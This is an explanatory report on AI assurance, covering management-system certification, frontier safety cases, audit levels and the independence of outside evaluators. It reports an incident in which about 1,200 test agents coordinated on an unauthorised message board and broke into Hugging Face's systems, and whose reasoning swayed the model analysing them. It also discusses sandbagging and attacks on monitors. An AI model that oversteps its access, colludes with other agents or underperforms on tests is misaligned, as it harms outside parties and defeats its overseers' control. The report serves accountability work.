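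Accreditation is an independent check on the organisations that certify or test others. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has watched certification firms assess AI management systems in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. It accredits these firms under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for certifying management systems. Laboratories come under ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers under ISO/IEC 17065, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* explains. Readers can therefore tell from the number on an accreditation whether a certifier was judging a product or an organisation.

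### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes this as the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI responsibly, so "system" here does not mean software. The certification company DQS says in *ISO 42001 explained* that its auditors examine the management system in two stages, issue a certificate if it conforms, and return periodically to check that it still does.

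An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing risks and that staff follow it, but the certificate does not state how the company's model behaves. The model may still give dangerous answers or invent facts. BSI, the British standards body, tells prospective customers that conforming to the standard does not guarantee compliance with any particular regulation. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the certified "organisation" can be a single department, so a buyer should read the certificate's scope first.

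Companies can blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a model without saying anything plainly false. IBM announced a certificate for the AI management system of Granite, its family of language models, and in the next sentence wrote that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models". A customer could easily conclude that someone had certified the models themselves.

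Still, a certificate for good management can be useful. A test result goes out of date when the developer changes the model. A sound procedure for testing each new version lasts longer, and no single test can show that a company has one. A certificate's value depends on the auditor, and ISO/IEC (2025) 42006, the standard for firms that audit and certify AI management systems, appeared only in July 2025, six months after Anthropic received its certificate.

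### How a safety case works

Certification checks something against a list of requirements. No such list has been agreed for the most dangerous things a frontier model might do, so some researchers want developers to write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

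The most detailed early example for AI is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It sets out an "inability" argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

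The template starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The researchers put no number on "unacceptable" because nobody can yet evaluate such a number reliably. They also left others to decide how much risk to accept, since that depends on the model's benefits.

The developer then splits the claim into conventional attacks and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it writes risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technically minded non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

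Next, it replaces each risk model with tasks that testers can score, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and sets a threshold. In the example, a non-expert using the model must not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. It adds the test results last, with evidence that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the model did not deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

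Two kinds of reasoning connect these steps. One splits a risk into parts, which requires showing that no part is missing. The other substitutes a test for a real attack, which requires showing that the test represents the attack. The researchers also list "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. For example, testers under commercial pressure could pick tasks the model performs badly on, and governments may keep some methods of attack secret. Evaluation results support only the lowest claims in the structure, and all the claims above them rest on judgement.

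Novel attacks are harder because nobody can test for a method that nobody has thought of. The template relies instead on evidence that the developer will monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case when it finds them, and be able to take the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues object that the template goes straight from this evidence to the claim, with no argument in between. This is a real gap, because even if all three arrangements worked as planned, an attack could still do its damage before anyone reacted. Goemans and colleagues themselves list this possibility as a defeater.

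More generally, Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI mostly start from a finished model and reason from the failure to find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety. At worst, the approach used for AI produces "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision the company has already made.

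The template was meant to cover only the decision to release, and the institute wrote that a full case would also deal with staff training and safety culture. The engineers are right that developers should build the argument from the start. But AI developers will have to rely more on testing for now, because nobody can yet explain a frontier model's behaviour from its design nearly as well as an engineer can explain why an engine should survive a bird strike.

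A document can be called a safety case and still be poor. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 uses the broader term "assurance case" and requires the argument to be sound, meaning that the reasoning is valid and every premise is true. According to IEEE's abstract, an earlier edition of the companion standard on assurance cases set requirements for their structure but not for the quality of their contents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument but does not claim that it would be sufficient or sound, even for models of the near future.

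Recent test results have also undermined the cyber version of the argument. The institute recommended it for systems with low enough capabilities and said confidence in it should fall as test scores approached the danger thresholds. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed the 32-step attack, and AISI later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its multi-step simulations. Developers can hardly claim that such models are unable to carry out cyberattacks, so they have to argue that safeguards will stop people from using the ability. AISI's *Safety Cases* has included a worked example of that argument since June 2025.

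### From 300 failures to "safe to release"

Suppose testers switch off a model's safeguards, set it one harmful task and watch it fail 300 times in a row. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1% per attempt. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of about 1%. At that rate, if users of the released model made 10,000 attempts at the same task, about 100 would succeed on average.

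More testing could lower the upper bound. The testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes to bring it to one expected success in 10,000 attempts. This would cost about $300,000 at the average of $10 an attempt that AISI reported for its cyber tasks. A large developer could afford that, but the result would cover only one task.

The developer needs other premises besides the test to support a claim about release. Suppose it plans to offer the model only through its own online service, and claims that the release will not lead to an unacceptable number of successful attacks of this kind over the next six months.

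| Premise | Could an evaluation support it? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will get no more out of the model than the testers did | Partly, if scores stop rising with better tools and bigger budgets | Judgement about techniques nobody has found yet |
| The task represents the real attack | Partly, through comparisons with human performance | Expert knowledge of real attacks |
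| The released model is the one that the testers examined | Partly, by repeating tests after release | Records of every change to the model |
| Users will make no more than 10,000 attempts | No | Usage data and intelligence about criminals |
| Safeguards will stop 99% of attempts | Partly, through red teaming | Records showing that the safeguards are on for every user |
| Monitoring will quickly catch the attempts that get through | Partly, through simulated attacks | Evidence about staffing and how staff handle alerts |
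| The company will cut off access in time | No | Written procedures, drills and someone with the authority to act |
| The remaining harm is acceptable | No | A decision by someone accountable for it |

If safeguards stop 99% of 10,000 attempts, 100 get through, and at a success rate of 1% the expected number of successes falls from 100 to one. This assumes that the attempts that get through are no more likely to succeed than those stopped. Skilled attackers are probably better at both evading the safeguards and finishing the attack, so the real number could be higher. The 99% is also much harder to establish than the 1%, because the formula for repeated failure does not work for red teaming.

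Monitoring is easier to test than the table might suggest. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. A company's willingness to act on an alert is harder to test. Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. An auditor can look for signs of willingness in a company's procedures and past conduct, but can't measure it by testing the model.

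How a model is released can change the conclusion even when the test result stays the same. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards, the developer cannot monitor how they use it, and nobody can recall the copies. The premises about safeguards, monitoring and response then all fail, and only the test, with its possible 100 successes, is left to support the claim.

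How many successful attacks are acceptable depends on the harm each one causes. A hundred defaced web pages are a nuisance, but one attack on a hospital's systems could kill people. Testing cannot determine how much of that risk the public should bear in exchange for the model's benefits.

### Assurance in hospitals, banks and offices

Most AI assurance does not concern catastrophic misuse. According to DSIT's 2024 research, the main customers of specialist assurance firms were in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Of the 1,347 business leaders the department surveyed in seven industries, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing and compliance audits. Familiarity fell to 62% for bias audits and only 35% for red teaming, one of the main methods frontier testers use.

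A bank that uses AI to decide on loans might need several kinds of assurance. In a bias audit, specialists could compare decisions for applicants who have similar finances but differ in sex or ethnicity. A data protection review would establish whether the bank may lawfully use customers' records this way. Security specialists would check who can read the data or alter the model, perhaps against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Someone would also have to examine governance, including who is accountable for wrong decisions and whether complaints lead to changes.

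In a hospital, performance on local patients is likely to matter most, because software that reads X-rays well in one place may do worse with older patients or different scanners. Firms already sell such checks. BSI offers to assess a client's algorithms, models and datasets, and uses an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias. A good result on AISI's tests of whether a model can break into a computer network would not help the bank or the hospital with any of this work.

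The people affected rarely want the details. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT found that participants judged technology by its brand, word of mouth and certification marks, but wanted more information about high-risk uses. Under ISAE 3000, a standard accountants use, practitioners may express a conclusion through a symbol only if a written report is readily available with it, because people can misunderstand a symbol on its own.

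### A result without a claim, and a certificate without a test

The definition of assurance is hardest to apply to a test result presented as evidence without a stated claim, such as a report that a model completed 22 of 32 attack steps. Accountants offer a comparable service, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out the checks a client has chosen and report their findings without drawing a conclusion. ISAE 3000 lists this among the services that are not assurance.

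Every result contains a small claim, in this case that the model completed 22 steps under the test conditions. An independent laboratory can give assurance that the measurement is accurate, but that assurance covers only the measurement. A bank that cites the figure to show that its own network is safe from the model is making a new claim, and has to supply the criterion and the rest of the argument itself.

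A company can receive a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 without any test of its models, and the certificate still counts as assurance because it has all four parts: a claim (that the management system meets the standard), a criterion (the standard itself), evidence (the auditors' findings) and an audience (customers). The definition does not require a test, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 lists audits and inspections as evidence alongside test results. However, the certificate is of no use to a customer who needs to know whether a chatbot will give patients the wrong dose. If the company had bought the same certificate without an audit, it would not be assurance, because it would have a claim and an audience but no evidence.

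## What an independent third party adds

When a company announces that a third party has examined its model, readers learn who did the work but not what kind it was. An outside laboratory can measure a model's capabilities without giving anyone grounds to rely on the model, and a company can argue that its own model is safe. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, has both measured models and checked companies' safety arguments. The table compares two of its projects with two that developers carried out themselves.

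| Who did the work | Evaluation | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI trained its downloadable model gpt-oss on biology data and tested it on laboratory protocols | Anthropic reported on the risk that its own models would commit sabotage |
| An outsider | METR measured how long a task GPT-5 could complete | METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report |

Outsiders can improve the company's own work as well as produce results that are easier to believe. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations. For example, it asked for further checks on the protocol questions, and OpenAI reran every model on a newer version of them because an earlier one had overestimated performance. OpenAI adopted nine of the recommendations and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the other eight.

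Outside evaluators are not always independent. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic used an agent based on its own model, Claude, to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. Anthropic was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model except OpenAI's o3, so rivalry does not seem to have skewed that result. Still, a company gains when a competitor's model looks dangerous, and companies that test each other also have a reason to be lenient.

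### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates four terms that people often use interchangeably. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. The British government's definition is narrower and covers only systems. Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used in training. Assessment covers evaluation, verification or both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

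Suppose the developer that promises to test every new model for cyber risk also promises to delay any that scores above a threshold. Measuring the latest model's score is evaluation, while checking the release records to see whether the company delayed the last model above the threshold is verification of a claim. An auditor would probably do both, compare the company's practices with an outside standard, and sign a conclusion.

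A company's own staff could do any of this work, and some companies have internal audit departments. Brundage and colleagues do not consider those departments independent enough to give credible assurance. Their proposed "frontier AI audit" therefore requires a third party, who must also have deep access to the company's unpublished information.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about everything else the company runs. They call this an abstraction error. A company might control its public chatbot tightly while its staff use an internal version with wider permissions, or it might relax a filter the week after the auditor leaves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI identified the model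 mainly responsible as an internal research prototype not intended for release. An audit that covered only OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how deeply the auditors look and how much they accept on the company's word. Like the accountants' levels, these measure confidence rather than safety. The claim that a company has not secretly trained another large model illustrates how the four levels differ.

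At AAL-1, or limited assurance, a small team examines a single system. The company lets the team query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. It also supplies an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about training. The team can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. It takes most other claims on trust, including the statement that there is no secret model. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples.

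AAL-2, moderate assurance, extends to the company's practices. Auditors see samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, unredacted safety cases and records of decisions. They also interview staff in several departments, rerun some of the company's tests to find out whether it ran them as described, and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But the auditors assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving them, so a company could hide a training run by leaving it out of the records.

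At AAL-3 (high assurance), auditors stay for years and may examine any system, process or decision, including the inner workings of every model, the training data and internal messages about safety. They review major decisions as the company makes them and track its computing power closely enough to notice a large secret training run. They still have to trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

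AAL-4, very high assurance, is for a company that may be using substantial money and skill to cheat. Several independently selected teams inspect buildings at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Tamper-evident logs cover all the company's computing infrastructure, so even a fairly small secret training run should show up. The auditors assume very little, mainly that nobody has found a new flaw in well-studied cryptography or an entirely new way to evade the checks. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

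| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

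Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because the tools do not exist. Nobody can yet account for all of a large company's computing power reliably enough to rule out a secret training run. Auditors also need a way to work on a model without stealing its secrets or revealing their tests to the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. An AAL-3 audit also needs institutions that are missing: several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect their work, and someone other than the company to pay them.

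### Who pays the evaluator

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free from commercial and political influence. That freedom has several parts, and an evaluator may have only some of them. For example, it may take no money from a developer but still let the developer choose the questions.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

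METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. This is a weaker conflict than a payment, since METR spent the credits on the investigation and could not keep them. But the credits also made the investigators dependent on OpenAI for the pace of their work. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI limited how fast those agents could work, and raised the limit tenfold over three visits.

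The reading agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics still question its independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who objects to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

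Accenture, a consulting company, has a more direct financial tie. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator "meaningfully independent". AFP reported that they said an evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no reward that depends on its findings.

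Anthropic wrote a month later that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. That is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture directly. Anthropic said the urgency of the work justified the payment and the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Wanting to be hired again can affect an evaluator's findings even if its fee does not depend on them. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once that client supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. To stay under those limits, an auditor needs about seven to ten clients of equal size, and there may not be that many frontier developers. Laws that license, fund or assign auditors could reduce this pressure.

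An evaluator that charges nothing may still hold back because it wants to be invited again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." To its credit, METR, which refused a fee, disclosed a similar pressure in a footnote. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

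### Who chooses the questions

OpenAI set the dates for METR's inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question is reasonable, though the answer could shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

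The exclusions probably mattered more. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR could not examine either. It also could not ask how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

In its own report on the incident, OpenAI described METR's work as a "third-party assessment" that had informed its analysis. METR provided independent findings about what the agents did, but no assurance about OpenAI's report, which it did not see before publication and which was outside the agreed scope of its checks. Readers could easily infer from OpenAI's description that METR had vouched for the report.

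### How much the evaluator can see

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and ended up giving them six. It initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR reported gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which duplicated the earlier ones.

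METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An outsider is most useful for checks like this, because METR no longer had to take OpenAI's word that the collection was nearly complete. It still had to take OpenAI's word on other matters, because it could not run the prototype mainly responsible for the attack or search OpenAI's systems itself.

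On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, with "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators can talk to a company's staff and watch it train models. They can also check whether it keeps its safety commitments, which makes their work more like an audit.

Anthropic went further in carrying out its pledge when it started giving a METR team employee-like access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR is the only evaluator with that much access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level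 access*. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four research organisations as assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. It will publish findings, but its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its role sounds closer to consulting than to assurance.

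OpenAI's programme does not provide employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual researchers and can choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

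Even so, the assessors will see far more than an ordinary tester does. Zvi Mowshowitz's view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* seems fair. He welcomed the choice of organisations and the work they would do, but insisted that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's Hugging Face report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They also changed some wording and emphasis after OpenAI commented on drafts. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and it stated that OpenAI had not.

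METR has more freedom at Anthropic. It can publish without approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may tell readers what kind of material it has removed and whether it agrees with the removal. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The phrase "works with independent evaluators" describes both arrangements, so readers need to know which evaluator did the work and on what terms.

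Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall in between. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency". Readers can then learn that there is a gap in the evidence, but not what is missing.

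### Jobs, and the employees who talk to evaluators

People who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it, and people who have just left one may favour it or bear a grudge. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors also cover waiting periods and conflicts of interest. Strict rules could exclude many of the few people who know how to do the work, and many experts hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that former employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company.

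Evaluators also depend on people who still work for the developer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job".

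Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. He said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

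OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said that its investigation had found a more serious breach than the researchers' letter described, but did not say what it was. METR declined to comment. Outsiders lack the evidence to decide between the accounts.

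The dismissals could make METR's work harder whichever account is true. Employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed have a good reason to avoid them all. CNBC (2026) quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI's list of employees approved to talk to Apollo may reassure the people on it. But it also lets the company choose who talks to Apollo, and it may leave out employees who have concerns.

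### A small field with new money

Evaluators are raising money quickly. CNBC reported that METR had secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. If Anthropic spreads its planned $1 billion evenly, it will spend at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture.

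There are still few experts. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so the six at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of its staff. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability programme at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now". At the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate, METR could pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits with its new money but would struggle to staff more than a few at a time.

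### Whether a government institute is a third party

A government institute passes the most obvious tests of independence. The AI Security Institute in Britain and CAISI in the United States did not build the models they test, do not charge developers a fee, and do not need to win the next contract to pay their staff. Brundage and colleagues list government bodies among the possible auditors and credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

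But the institutes depend on voluntary access, much as METR does. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute in September 2026. An institute that publishes a harsh finding may worry that it won't get access to the next model. The institutes also tell developers about weaknesses they find. If a developer repairs a safeguard on an institute's advice and the institute then tests the repair, the institute is partly judging its own work. This is why financial auditors face restrictions on consulting for the companies they audit.

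Governments also have interests of their own. CAISI is responsible for defending American interests against regulation abroad, so a foreign buyer might reasonably wonder how it would treat an American company's model. A third party should be independent of a product's buyers as well as its maker, but governments buy a lot of AI, and the British institute's department encourages officials to use AI.

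Usage of the term "third party" is not settled either. In its answer to a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes separately from "independent third party labs". This suggests that OpenAI saw the institutes as a different kind of tester, though the only evidence is the wording of one answer.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should hold too much power over AI. Some of the group work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to receive much of the auditing work. The argument about hiring and keeping up applies more to CAISI than to the British institute, which has far more money.

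Whether an institute counts as a third party depends on who is relying on it and for what. The British institute is independent enough of OpenAI to credibly measure what a new model can do for ministers who need to know. A hospital in another country that wants assurance about an American product has more reason to seek a second opinion from a private evaluator, but it should still ask how separate the two opinions are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR works with the British institute, belongs to a consortium run by NIST (CAISI's parent agency), and gives technical support to the European Union's AI Office.

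## The argument for keeping the two functions apart

The British and American institutes test frontier models, but neither will vouch for a model's safety. Official documents and proposals for regulating AI auditors offer four reasons for this. The science is not yet mature enough to establish that a model is safe. A tester that depends on invitations could lose them by passing judgement. Nobody should vouch for something they helped to design or repair. And a public body can test a few frontier models, but not the many thousands of products that companies build with them.

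These reasons do not all support the same remedy. A government could put testing and assurance in two organisations, or give them to two teams in one organisation. It could also have a single team publish its measurements without drawing a conclusion about safety.

### Whether the science can support a verdict

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has refused to certify models since its first months. In February 2024 it wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. In October it explained that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. A month later, after evaluating 16 models in its first year, it wrote: "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." That goes further than the October statement, because "never" sounds like a settled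 policy that would hold even if the science matured.

The two institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, from December 2024, illustrates the difficulty. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of 40 capture-the-flag tasks at least once in ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. They could vouch for those figures, but the version they tested had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. A verdict on that version would not have covered the product that people received. The testers also spent much less on each task than a person doing it by hand would have cost. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) therefore told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

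The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have changed its position, though it now states it less bluntly. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists finding weaknesses, strengthening safeguards and informing companies' release decisions among the institute's tasks, but does not mention certification. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, described the institute's role as building an evidence base about risks, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In some ways testing has become harder since 2024. In its July 2026 study of cheating, AISI warned that pressure to keep pace with faster releases could make it hard for outside testers to do the checks needed for high-confidence results.

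However, a tester can report a modest conclusion without declaring a model safe. Accountants' limited assurance and the lowest level on Brundage and colleagues' scale both allow for this. AISI could likewise report that it had found no sign of a specified dangerous ability.

Giving no verdict also causes a problem, because people then infer one. The government encourages this. In the factsheet, it said it was publishing the institute's evidence to build trust, and called the work "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI. The Cabinet Office used the test of GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. If people are going to rely on a test anyway, the scientists who ran it are better able than a press office to tell them how far to rely on it.

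This is a good argument for narrow claims, but even limited assurance needs a criterion, and for most dangerous abilities nobody has agreed on one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private bodies licensed to check AI systems separate the criteria they can already measure reliably from those they cannot. It would also require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question.

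The immaturity of the science is also a reason for nobody to certify models as safe, rather than a reason to give the job to someone other than AISI. A private auditor has no better methods than AISI and no access to state secrets, so if AISI cannot certify a model as safe, the auditor can't either.

Even with better methods, measuring a risk would still differ from accepting it. Kalkar and colleagues call an evaluator's findings "evidence, not verdicts", and want regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them.

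### Testing by invitation

To test a model well, AISI needs a version without the usual safety training, along with other help from the developer. In 2024 it also asked for the ability to train the model further, the results of the developer's own tests, and regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best. It was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model to gain time before a release. All of this depends on developers' goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, points out that developers cooperate at their own discretion and can stop at any time.

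Ministers describe the relationship in similar terms. In an exchange printed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a questioner asked a minister whether the government would have the institute draw up red lines for AI systems used in Britain. The minister did not commit to this, but said that developers respected the institute: "That is why it has early access". If access depends on developers' respect, an institute that condemned their products could plausibly lose that access.

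The evidence that evaluators risk losing access by passing judgement is weaker than the reasoning. Developers have withheld models from AISI even though it passes no judgement on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it requested to their latest models, and Anthropic reportedly withheld one in September 2026. METR does pass judgement on Anthropic's safety arguments, yet it has closer access to the company than any other evaluator. Even so, worry about future invitations affected how METR drafted its report on OpenAI, so evaluators can feel this pressure without losing access.

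A legal right of access would seem to remove the problem. AISI hoped for something like this in 2024, when the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which AISI called a critical step towards "the power and independence" it needed. In an October 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan still described the institute's testing as voluntary collaboration. The European Union has since gained the power to evaluate models under its own law.

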